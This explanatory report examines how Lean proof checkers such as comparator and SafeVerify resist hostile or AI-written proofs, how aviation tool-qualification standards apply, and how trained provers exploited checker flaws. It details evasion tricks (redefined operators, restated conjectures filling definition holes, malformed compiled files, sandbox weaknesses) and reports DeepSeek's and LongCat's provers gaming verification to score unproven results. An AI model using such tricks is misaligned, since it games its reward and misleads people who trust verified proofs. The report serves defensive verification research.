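Limperg's false theorem passes the first two checks but fails the third, because lean4checker sends every stored declaration through the kernel again. The `--fresh` option extends this to imported files. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically on each new version of a project, partly to deter simple attacks. But lean4checker starts only after Lean has built the project, and if malicious code took over the computer during the build, nothing that runs there afterwards can be trusted.

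Rute gave an example that passes the first three checks. His file appears to prove that 1 + 0 = 0, because an earlier line changes the meaning of the plus sign. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem is true of the new operation. Lean4checker does not check whether a theorem is the one the user wanted, and Rute noted that it does not even check that the theorem is there. Two unofficial tools already compared a submitted proof with a reference statement. He asked Lean's developers to maintain an official one and to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

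### How comparator checks a proof

Comparator is the official tool that Lean's developers went on to build. It needs two files, a "challenge" from someone the user trusts and a "solution" from someone they may not. The *Comparator* documentation describes a procedure that works as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in the challenge file, with `sorry` in place of a proof. A configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms.
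2. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a running program. The program can read any file, but can write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, which gives access to devices.
3. In a second, stricter sandbox, lean4export converts the compiled challenge to text.
4. Comparator compiles and exports the solution in the same way. Any metaprograms in the solution run during this step, inside the sandbox.
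5. Comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both texts, and that every declaration used in the statement is the same too. It also compares the basic declarations that have a special meaning to the kernel.
6. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
7. It sends the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through nanoda.

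Rute's file would fail at step 5, because its plus sign refers to a different operation from the one in the challenge. Limperg's false theorem would pass the build but fail at step 7.

The documentation promises a correct result only under certain assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the project's build settings and everything the challenge imports.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other possibly hostile file, in a way that could have altered the challenge.
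- The sandbox works, and the solution cannot escape from it. This includes trusting the operating system and the hardware.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if nanoda is switched on, at least one of the two kernels is.
- The user is not running comparator from a privileged account.

Users can easily break the second assumption by accident. Someone who receives a proof from an AI model may open it in an editor to look for the blue check marks, and the editor will run any metaprograms in the file. Those metaprograms could change the challenge file, so if the user then runs comparator on the same machine, it may check the proof against a statement they didn't write.

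Comparator's sandboxing program, landrun, also has a vulnerability. The documentation gives a special launch command to guard against it until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1. Henrik Böving, who explained comparator's design on the Lean forum, was uneasy about giving untrusted code write access to `/dev` and invited suggestions for tighter limits.

Whether comparator uses a second kernel, nanoda, depends on its version and settings. The June 2026 edition of Lean's manual describes support for nanoda, but an older edition predates it. The sample configuration in comparator's documentation leaves nanoda off. A report that comparator accepted a proof is therefore incomplete unless it names the kernels that checked the proof.

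Both editions reserve comparator for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes, and the newer one adds "unaligned AI" to the list. This restriction fits awkwardly with the manual's definition of malicious code, which covers every unreviewed AI proof, even if little depends on it.

### Answering a conjecture by restating it

Sometimes the person who sets a challenge does not know the answer and wants the solution to supply it. Comparator allows this through "definition holes", which are definitions that the challenge leaves blank. Its documentation gives the example of asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, is true:

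```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with True or False, then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. But the solver can write this instead:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which takes one step to prove. For a definition hole, Comparator checks that the name, type, universe levels and safety level match the challenge, that the definition uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The restated conjecture passes all of these checks. No kernel could reject the proof, because it is valid. According to the documentation, a person or another program should therefore check every solution that fills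 a definition hole.

Not every hole has this problem. In another example from the documentation, the solver must supply a number greater than 37. Defining the number as 38 and proving 37 < 38 fully solves the challenge.

Challenge writers can often avoid the hole by leaving no blank to fill. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For each one, an AI model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. An existing formal version asked for the number itself, which did not fit the format, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three separate conjectures, one for each value. If there had been a blank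 for the number, a model could have defined it as "the smallest number of colours that works".

### Why comparator does not load compiled files

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify, one of the two tools Rute mentioned, before comparator existed. According to the *SafeVerify* documentation, it takes one compiled file with the target statement and another with the submission. It rechecks the contents of both with the kernel, then checks that everything in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same content unless the target left them unfinished, and the submission may use only Lean's three standard axioms. By default, SafeVerify does not recheck imported files, and users have to set up their own sandbox for compiling the submission.

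SafeVerify differs from comparator mainly in that it loads the submission's compiled file directly into memory. In January 2026, Hanson reported in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* that a malformed declaration in a compiled file could get an invalid proof past both lean4checker and SafeVerify, but not past comparator. GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify within six hours. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions marked as unsafe, but it checked for them only after an earlier step had dropped them.

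Böving did not think such fixes could solve the underlying problem. Lean loads a compiled file by copying it into memory and following the addresses inside it without checking them, and he expected that a skilled attacker could find many other ways to abuse this. Comparator's main process instead reads only exported text and builds every expression from scratch. Böving described everyday Lean as a fast route for well-meaning users, which cuts corners on the assumption that nobody is trying to break it. He suspected that Rocq's kernel has a similar weakness, since it also relies on its data having the proper form.

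Vlad Tsyrklevich questioned on the forum whether this threat deserved so much effort, asking who besides AI companies should care about a rigged proof. He was more worried that another contributor's code could take over his computer when he opened it for review. Böving mentioned automated competitions and admitted that comparator was partly marketing, since people kept posting simple tricks online as evidence that Lean was deeply flawed. TheoremMarketplace, a website that pays bounties for proofs, used SafeVerify. The site's creator, Vadim Fomin, said that it ran on play money because he was not confident that the system was robust.

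### Benchmarks and competitions

AI benchmarks are now the main public use of these tools. *SafeVerify* reports that the tool has been used to verify some solutions for the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used it to test AI models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each model worked in one isolated container, a second container compiled its proof, and a third ran SafeVerify. Only the proof's source text left the first container, so a model gained nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

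Adamczewski then ran comparator on every submission from Claude Opus 4.8, the best-scoring model on the full set. SafeVerify had accepted proofs for 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected five of these, all for conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. This corrected the score to 144, or 29% instead of 30%. The small difference suggests that the model's solutions did not depend on weaknesses specific to SafeVerify, but a flaw in the kernel could have affected both tools.

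*FrontierMath Erdős* relies on comparator alone. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the others scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an accepted proof as definitive, but acknowledge that this still depends on Lean's kernel, comparator and the sandbox. That dependence matters more on a benchmark with so few successes because, as the earlier calculation showed, a checker flaw produces a larger share of the accepted proofs when genuine ones are rare. However, with only about two successes, experts can also read each proof.

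Lean's developers run a benchmark called lean-eval. On its leaderboard page, they ask for hard problems that usually have a known informal solution. Under the rules in *Lean Eval*, a problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda must always check it. Solvers may edit only their own files, while a fixed file connects their theorem to the official statement. Lean-eval uses a version of comparator that comes with Lean and runs it in a different sandbox, bubblewrap.

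Comparator's documentation says the tool was originally meant to support the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of prize competitions for AI models, and credits the AIMO team with feedback. However, the AIMO competition running in December 2025 did not test the tool. Buzzard, an adviser to AIMO, wrote in the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) that the competition had nothing to do with Lean.

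### The cost of full checking during training

Replaying every declaration takes time, which matters most when developers train a prover on millions of attempts. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, told Rute in 2025 that a full replay suits important results but not a training loop. AXLE, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math that has handled more than 500 million requests, deliberately skips full replay to save time. The paper *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks for `sorry`, extra axioms and altered statements, but assumes that everything in the environment went through the kernel in the normal way, so a file that used Limperg's trick could pass.

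On 1,000 real requests, AXLE's typical response time was about 1/10 of SafeVerify's and 1/99 of comparator's. Xin and colleagues argue that AI-generated proofs rarely contain the attacks AXLE doesn't check for. That may be true of current models, but training can make a rare attack common if the checker rewards it. Xin and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify rejecting `sorry` and altered statements, writing that a more lenient verifier would teach a model to game the reward.

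Developers could run the fast check on every attempt and comparator on a random sample. If comparator takes 99 times as long, running it on 1% of attempts would roughly double the total checking time. With 3,072 attempts per training step, as in the earlier example, comparator would examine about 31 of them. In the simple training model, where an exploit starts at one attempt in a million, sampling would have a roughly 90% chance of catching the exploit by the twelfth step, when it would make up about 5% of attempts. Sampling would reveal only exploits that comparator can detect.

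### Kernel bugs that survive export

The main objection to this approach is that a sandbox cannot protect users from a bug in the kernel. Böving accepted this limit, writing that comparator is meant to be a judge that nobody can trick without finding a kernel bug that works even on properly formed input.

Two of the Lean bugs described earlier show the difference. Exploiting the one fixed on 22 July required a metaprogram in the kernel's own process, so it did not affect comparator. The bug in nested inductive types, fixed six days later, could affect comparator because its harmful part was a declaration that lean4export could write to a text file like any other. The kernel would then make the same mistake.

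The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 list five known soundness problems, including those two. Three of the five did not affect comparator users. The remaining two survived export, and according to the notes, comparator was vulnerable to such bugs unless it also used a separate checker such as nanoda.

Comparator therefore makes many flaws unreachable, which brings their probability b to zero, but it leaves b unchanged for flaws that a plain text file can trigger. A search that writes only ordinary-looking definitions and proofs, with no metaprogram, could still find one of those. Switching on nanoda might not stop the resulting proof either, as Kumar's proof against both kernels showed. After the July bug, Lean's developers promised in the Lean Language Reference to invest in further hardening, more tests and more independent checkers.

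## The view from safety certification that evidence should match the consequences of failure

Lean's manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases but leaves users to decide which cases those are. Safety standards for aircraft, cars and trains contain rules for a similar decision. They specify when engineers may let a software tool's result replace a test or a human review, and what evidence about the tool they must produce first. Engineers call this process tool qualification. The amount of evidence required depends partly on how much harm a wrong result could do.

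Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, explained aviation's basic rule for tool qualification to researchers who build verification tools. A tool needs qualification if engineers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a step that certification requires, and nobody verifies its output. It must then provide at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. A proof checker that replaces a human review must therefore be at least as dependable as the reviewers, but it need not be perfect.

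### Three criteria and five levels

Aircraft developers follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. They give each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst that could happen if it failed. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, from planning to testing. The developers then decide which of three criteria applies to each tool:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that generates source code from a design.
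2. The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
3. The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, but replaces only that step.

The software level and the criterion together select one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
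|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, with many deaths | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major loss of safety margins | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor, such as annoyance to the crew | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The table leaves out level E because a failure there has no effect on safety.

A proof checker's output never becomes part of the aircraft, so the checker falls under criterion 2 or 3 and never needs more than TQL-4, even if a false proof could lead to a crash. The same checker can need TQL-5 in one project and TQL-4 in another, depending on what work engineers drop because of it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, traces the stricter treatment to DO-178C's reliance on several filters, each of which may catch errors that another missed. If a tool's result justifies removing a second filter, the tool must be thorough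 enough to make up for the loss.

### What the levels demand

DO-330, a companion document, lists the evidence for each level. At TQL-5, the tool's user does most of the work. The user writes down what the project needs the tool to do, installs the tool where the project will run it, and tests it there against those requirements. The user must also review whether the requirements cover everything the project wants to claim, record which version was tested, and analyse the tool's known problems. Pothon points out that the user can do this without any data from the tool's developer. In principle, a company could qualify Lean's kernel at TQL-5 without looking at its source code.

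TQL-4 requires a description of every function of the tool, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that the tool works as described. The requirements at TQL-1 are close to those for level A flight software. They include checks on the design and code, and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercise. The tests must also cover every function that the tool uses from an external component, such as a library. The GMP errors that could make Lean's kernel unsound were in such a component. But DO-330 requires these tests of external components only at TQL-1, so no proof checker would have to undergo them.

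DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires the method behind a tool to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. According to Cofer, peer-reviewed papers are the typical evidence, and the requirement does not cover the program that implements the method. The committee left the program's soundness to tool qualification because it did not want to discourage the use of formal methods. Papers about Lean's logic would satisfy DO-333's requirement, but they could not have revealed the July bug, which was in the code.

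Cofer also told the researchers that the standard for verification tools is lower than they had imagined. A good set of tests can be enough for TQL-5, whereas Candle's developers proved their checker correct down to its machine code.

### Cars, trains and industrial equipment

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers first ask whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce a safety-relevant error or let one through. If it could, they estimate how likely the project is to prevent or detect the malfunction. The two answers give a tool confidence level. A tool is at level 1, and needs no qualification, if it cannot cause or miss such an error or if detection is very likely. Medium confidence in detection gives level 2, and low confidence gives level 3. A proof checker would probably get a lower level if its users kept testing the verified software instead of relying on the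 proof alone.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applied this procedure to a model checker, a program that checks whether a design can reach a forbidden state. The study gave two reasons why the tool might miss a critical failure: the check had not run, or someone had applied the specifications wrongly. It then validated the tool on tests covering a subset of all cases, which it considered sufficient. Neither reason involves a bug in the tool's reasoning, the kind of failure that matters most for a proof checker under attack.

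IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, sort tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as those that track document versions, cannot affect the executable program. T2 tools can miss an error but cannot create one, so this class includes proof checkers. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. A checker is in class T2 whether it supplements the tests or replaces them.

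### Leaving out a test on level A software

Suppose an autopilot with level A software has several modes for steering left and right, and exactly one of them must be active at any time. Cofer uses a similar requirement in one of his examples. Engineers would normally review the source code against the requirement and then test the compiled program. They now have a tool that can prove that the source code meets it.

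If the proof replaces only the review, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5. If the engineers also want to leave out the tests, criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) illustrates criterion 2 with a proof tool that justifies leaving out tests. The tests would have run the compiled program, so they might have revealed a compiler error that a proof about the source code could not detect.

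The company could qualify the whole tool, but someone would then have to describe and verify every function, including the search for proofs. If an AI model guides the search, it is hard to see how anyone could describe the model's behaviour in the detail that TQL-4 requires. A new version of the model would also need new evidence.

Alternatively, the prover could write out each proof as a certificate for a separate checker. DO-178C does not require qualification for a tool whose output engineers verify, so the prover would not need it, and the company could replace the prover at any time. The company would instead qualify the checker, still at TQL-4, because the checker's verdict would now justify leaving out the tests. Documenting and verifying the checker's few hundred lines of code would take far less work than doing so for a whole prover.

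An appendix to DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified one. Engineers have to show which verification objectives the qualified tool covers and that they have configured it correctly. They must also make sure that a single error cannot affect both tools, and that the unqualified tool cannot interfere with the qualified one. Comparator uses sandboxes and exported text files to prevent such interference.

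The certificate route avoids even more qualification work if an AI model writes the flight software itself. The model then falls under criterion 1 and would need TQL-1 at level A, unless engineers verify the code it writes. Pothon's 2015 paper describes the same arrangement for an ordinary code generator. The generator needs no qualification, and the tool that verifies its output needs only TQL-5, as long as engineers claim credit only for verifying the source code. They must still establish other properties separately, such as the program's longest running time. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes an industrial strategy that relies on an automated verification tool to certify real-time flight software.

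For AI-written software, qualifying the checker at TQL-5 could therefore replace qualifying the model at TQL-1. If the model's developers also train it on the checker's verdicts, the checker would be under the most optimization pressure of any component while requiring the least evidence.

### The Kind 2 study

Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa tried both routes on Kind 2, an open-source model checker, under a NASA contract. They simulated the qualification outside any real aircraft project. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that the agency wanted to know whether qualifying such tools was feasible, because it had rarely been done. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

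For the first route, the team prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. According to *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), the package includes test cases based on the features of the modelling language. For the second route, Kind 2 produced a certificate for each property it claimed to have proved. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* justifies this by noting that a model checker can show the steps leading to a violation, but most model checkers supply no evidence when they report that a property holds.

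A counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step shows how a certificate can work. To prove that the counter never reaches 7, the certificate supplies the fact that it is always even. Three claims then remain to check:

1. The counter is even at the start.
2. If it is even before a step, it is even afterwards.
3. No even number is equal to 7.

A model checker may search for a long time to find the right fact, but nobody has to trust that search. An SMT solver proves the remaining claims and writes out its reasoning, which a simpler program, the LFSC checker, checks. A second certificate covers the translation of the engineer's model into logic by comparing Kind 2's translation with one from JKind, another model checker. Without this comparison, a translation error could lead Kind 2 to prove the property for a different design.

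According to *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, qualifying the automatic prover Alt-Ergo as a whole took two or three person-months. The team wrote a 65-page description of the qualified modules, disabled every feature the description did not cover, and ran about 600 tests. The developers also reviewed all the code and improved some of it, but they would have to repeat the process for every future version. *DesCert* (2022), a research project on producing certification evidence, generated only modest qualification evidence because a rigorous effort under DO-330 would have been "an extremely costly exercise".

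Even two months would be too long for a kernel under active repair. Lean's developers released four versions with kernel fixes in the summer of 2026, the first two six days apart. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on another verification tool, describes the same conflict between frequent releases and DO-330's control over versions. A separate checker with a stable certificate format, like the verified SAT checkers described earlier, would largely avoid this problem.

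### Evidence about accidents and evidence about selection

These standards mainly address accidental errors. DO-178C's predecessor required a verification tool to meet its requirements "under normal operational conditions", and Pothon writes that the committee meant TQL-5 to be equally rigorous. For a proof checker, normal conditions presumably mean proofs from engineers who want their software to work. A prover trained on the checker's verdicts may submit very different proofs, but the standards require the same qualification level no matter who or what wrote them.

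Service history is the evidence weakened most when an AI system starts writing the proofs. Pothon describes how a company could qualify a tool at TQL-5 and keep its other checks while recording the results. If some of those checks never find an error, the company can use the record to argue for TQL-4 and drop them. If it uses a proof tool this way on 3,000 pieces of software and the tests never reveal an error that the tool missed, it can be 95% confident that the tool misses such errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. That figure no longer applies if the company later switches from its engineers' proofs to those of an AI prover, and by then it has dropped the tests that might have caught any errors the tool misses.

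The company could treat the new prover as a change in the tool's operational environment, for which DO-330 already requires an impact analysis, and start a new record with the tests back in place. But if developers kept training the prover on the checker's verdicts, the new record could also go out of date.

Requirements-based tests remain more reliable when an AI writes the proofs, because a kernel that rejects an invalid proof in a test will normally reject the same proof from an AI prover. They are weaker evidence about untested cases. Six hundred tests may represent ordinary use quite well, but an AI prover's large search can find cases they left out. Lean's July bug involved type parameters that no constructor uses, an unusual feature that a test-writer could easily overlook.

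The analysis of known problems would also have to change. A company can often tolerate a known bug by telling its engineers to avoid the feature that triggers it. An AI prover may use that feature anyway, so the company would need an automatic filter to reject proofs that use it.

In a 2015 paper, Pothon suggests that two dissimilar proof tools, each at TQL-5, might replace a single tool at TQL-4. The tools could not share libraries, and they might not count as dissimilar if they were written in the same language. He presents this as his own view because an industry forum could not agree. In principle, he gives no credit for using two unqualified tools together, since neither earns any alone, but he notes that some projects have had such pairs accepted for simple file comparisons. His precautions reduce the risk that both tools contain the same error, but they would not have stopped Kumar's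 July proof, which exploited a different bug in each of two Lean kernels.

A formal proof that the checker follows its logic loses none of its value as evidence, because it covers every input. A person's review of the formal requirement also remains useful, because it does not depend on the proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier that can help such reviewers. It checks the code that a system called Copilot generates, and can show auditors every claim it proved with a description of what the claim means.

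Tests of the compiled program can reveal only errors that occur in the cases someone runs, but they too keep much of their value, because a prover trained only to satisfy the checker is not rewarded for making faulty software pass them. A company using an AI prover on level A software therefore has good reason to stay within criterion 3 and keep its tests, even if a checker qualified at TQL-4 would allow it to drop them.

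## Do trained provers exploit flaws without being asked to?

The best-documented case of a prover exploiting a flaw during ordinary training dates from spring 2025. A DeepSeek model had learned to write Lean files that DeepSeek's software accepted as proofs, although Lean's kernel had never checked them. Nobody had asked the model to look for bugs. Its developers noticed the unusual proofs but mistook them for evidence of a mathematical skill.

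### Thirteen extra problems

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presented two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both main parts of the training depended on whether Lean accepted a proof. In expert iteration, the current model attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and every accepted proof is added to the training data for the next model. In reinforcement learning, each step used 8,192 attempts, 32 at each of 256 problems. An attempt earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, another reward favoured proofs that kept to a planned list of lemmas, but it did not measure validity.

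Each model could write Lean code directly or reason in words first. Reasoning first usually helped. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the large model solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without. The small model solved more problems without reasoning (23) than with it (11), although it did better with reasoning on every other benchmark in the paper. Its 23 solutions included 13 problems that the large model had not solved.

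Ren and colleagues reported this result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used two of Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, while the large model did not. They suggested that using these functions helped with problems that need careful handling of cardinal numbers.

The paper's appendix includes two of these solutions. On the second day of the Lean users' forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that both solutions used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to contain nothing else of substance. Jason Rute agreed that one looked wrong, because it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI.

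### Which component failed

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for results that fit the current goal. If it cannot finish the proof, it lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder equivalent to `sorry`, so the user can keep working on the rest of the file. Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which failed to give this warning when a proof also left a universe level unsettled, as the cardinal functions could. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel or adding it to its environment. It reported no error, so the build appeared to succeed.

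People in Jiang's thread first suspected the interface that evaluation software uses to send files to Lean. Thomas Zhu ruled this out by compiling DeepSeek's solutions directly in Lean 4.9.0, which still gave no warning. The fault was therefore in Lean's front end, which processes a file before the kernel checks anything.

DeepSeek's software made the problem worse by accepting a proof whenever Lean reported no error. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project before leaving the company, said that the previous version judged proofs by Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too. Patrick Massot thought the main bug was that DeepSeek's software did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute at first called the fault in Lean a soundness bug, but dropped the term after Massot objected that it applies only to the kernel.

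Such a fault is an environment flaw, an error outside the kernel that lets a bad proof count as good. (Here "environment" means the surrounding software, not Lean's store of accepted theorems.) Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which common checks would have caught it:

| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Catches the false success? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | No | Lean reports no error |
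| Printing the theorem's axioms | Yes | Lean complains that the theorem does not exist |
| lean4checker alone | No | It rechecks stored theorems, and Lean never stored this one |
| Comparing the file with a reference statement | Yes | The required theorem is missing |

Lean's manual ranks lean4checker above printing the axioms, but in this case printing the axioms catches the problem and lean4checker alone does not. Printing the axioms works here only by luck, because it is meant to reveal extra axioms, not missing theorems.

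Accounts differ on which versions of Lean had the bug. Tests in the forum thread found it only up to version 4.12.0, while *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a survey of errors in Lean benchmarks, lists all versions before 4.20.0. The later number may reflect a separate bug that Zhu found in version 4.19.0 during the investigation. In that version, the command for printing axioms could report none for a theorem that used `sorry`, although Lean still showed an error message. DeepSeek's models used the older version, so they could not have exploited this second bug.

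### Coincidence or learned habit?

Zhu first thought the model had hit on the combination by chance. He changed his mind after finding that the cardinal functions, which the small model used "completely out of the blue", helped to trigger the bug. Without the cardinal functions, `apply?` would normally produce a warning in such a proof, and the functions proved nothing useful by themselves. Training on the software's verdict would have discarded files that used only `apply?` or only the cardinal functions, and kept files that used both.

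The exploit may have spread more through expert iteration than through reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to improve the mode that reasons first, but the 13 extra solutions came from the mode that writes code directly. That mode learned from proofs collected during expert iteration, which concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved. Spurious proofs make up a larger share of accepted proofs on such problems.

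Rute wondered why the model had not used `apply?` everywhere if the tactic could close any goal. Leni Aniva, another participant, suggested that training had not lasted long enough for the exploit to become dominant. The choice of problems may also have slowed it. For reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues selected problems that the model could already sometimes solve, which reduced the advantage of an exploit over a real proof.

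Xin said that he had never seen `apply?` in proofs from the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which used the same testing environment. A prover can therefore go through a whole training project without using a flaw that is available to it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes too far when it claims that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

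### The corrected scores

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench's leaderboard, ran SafeVerify on DeepSeek's 49 submitted solutions, and all passed. He then compared the formal problems with the originals and found that mistakes had made two of them much too easy. Correcting those statements, a change unrelated to `apply?`, lowered the score to 47 of 657. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover that solved 86 of the problems, uses 47 as DeepSeek's score in its comparison.

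DeepSeek's original paper reported a combined total of 62 solved PutnamBench problems, adding the small model's 13 extra solutions to the large model's 49. In August 2025, GasStationManager wrote that a revised version of the paper acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

Forum members also found the exploit in one of the 439 solutions DeepSeek published for miniF2F, a set of 488 problems taken largely from school competitions. The task was to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The solution stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies the result, but gave only `apply?` as its proof. DeepSeek later removed this file and lowered its score in one category of the validation problems from 18 out of 18 to 17.

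GasStationManager took this as a sign that the large model had used the exploit too, because the paper's table lists those results under the large model's name. But Ren and colleagues explain that they collected the validation results during a training stage in which a general-purpose model planned the proofs and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the details, so the smaller prover may have written the faulty proof. Whichever model wrote it, expert iteration could have added the proof to the training data as a success, because that process kept whatever the software accepted.

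### What happened after Lean fixed the bug

Fixing Lean did not change what the model had already learned. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* describes 2026 tests of the same small model with Lean 4.15.0, which no longer dropped the theorem silently. The model still produced incomplete proofs that compiled and passed the usual scan for `sorry`. The researchers found them by printing the axioms of every accepted theorem, which revealed the placeholder.

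On PutnamBench, this audit removed 4 supposed successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. The researchers also tried a tree search, which breaks a problem into smaller goals and uses Lean's verdicts to choose where to make further attempts. The audit removed 11 of the search's supposed successes at 32 attempts and 19 at 128. The researchers do not attribute the higher numbers to the search, and the prover did not learn during these tests.

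These figures give a rough idea of how large b, the probability that one attempt hits a flaw, can be after training. The prover made 32 attempts at each of the 659 PutnamBench problems in this study, or 21,088 in total. Four false successes mean a rate of at least 1 in about 5,300, compared with the 1 in 10 million used in the earlier examples. That rate is for a weak scan and a prover that already tended to exploit `apply?`, so it cannot be used to estimate b for the kernel.

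The share of spurious proofs also seems to rise on harder problems, as the formula b / (b + g) predicts. Only one of DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F solutions had the fault. On PutnamBench at 32 attempts, Ren and colleagues originally credited the small model with 9 or 11 solutions, depending on the mode, and the later audit removed 4. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of Lean, and not all the miniF2F solutions came from the small model.

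### Axioms, altered files and faulty statements

Provers can also benefit from simpler mistakes. Rute recalled in Jiang's thread that Graph2Tac, an earlier AI prover he helped develop, had used an axiom stating False because its developers had not thought to exclude it. He later found contradictory axioms in problems from ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its new models. He warned that a model could use them to prove anything and might have inflated its score this way, but he had not shown that DeepSeek's models did so.

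The developers of another prover caught it exploiting their checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that language models may use coding tricks to write files that compile but do not properly prove the given theorem. The developers compared the original problems with the output of a prover that had learned to do this, and identified nine patterns of cheating. This is a second clear sign that such behaviour can emerge in training, and the tricks were more varied than those DeepSeek's model used.

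Provers also exploit faulty statements. Zhu found a wrongly formalised miniF2F problem that DeepSeek's model appeared to have solved by using the mistake. DeepSeek's revised paper gives another example, a problem from the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench whose assumptions contradicted each other. The resulting proofs can be valid, so these cases concern Pollack's informal question about what a theorem says.

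| Where the weakness was | Reported case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Graph2Tac | A check that excluded an axiom stating False |
| Placeholders | DeepSeek's small model in Lean 4.15.0 | A check of the axioms behind each accepted theorem |
| Reporting | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in Lean 4.9.0 | A check that the theorem existed |
| Source file | LongCat's prover | A comparison between the problem and the submitted code |
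| Statement | miniF2F and CombiBench problems | A correct formal version of the problem |

None of these cases involved a kernel bug or a metaprogram that tampered with Lean. A contributor to Jiang's thread worried that a model could run operating-system commands from a Lean file and force the checking program to report success. Zhu thought this very unlikely because models would not have seen examples in their training data. Alex Meiburg replied that a model might start by calling an outside program for a difficult calculation and go on to use such tools more widely. He added that he would not worry until someone had seen a prover make such a call, and Zhu accepted his criticism.

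### Why kernel exploits might go unreported

Provers probably find flaws in reporting long before they find flaws in the kernel. As Zhu observed, a model needs to write `apply?` only once to discover that it works. The known kernel bugs require much more unusual input, such as a nested inductive type with an unused parameter. Once a prover has an easy exploit that reliably earns the reward, it gains nothing more in training by finding a harder one. That changes when developers fix the easy flaws, so how provers behaved in 2025 may be a poor guide to what later provers will do under stricter checks.

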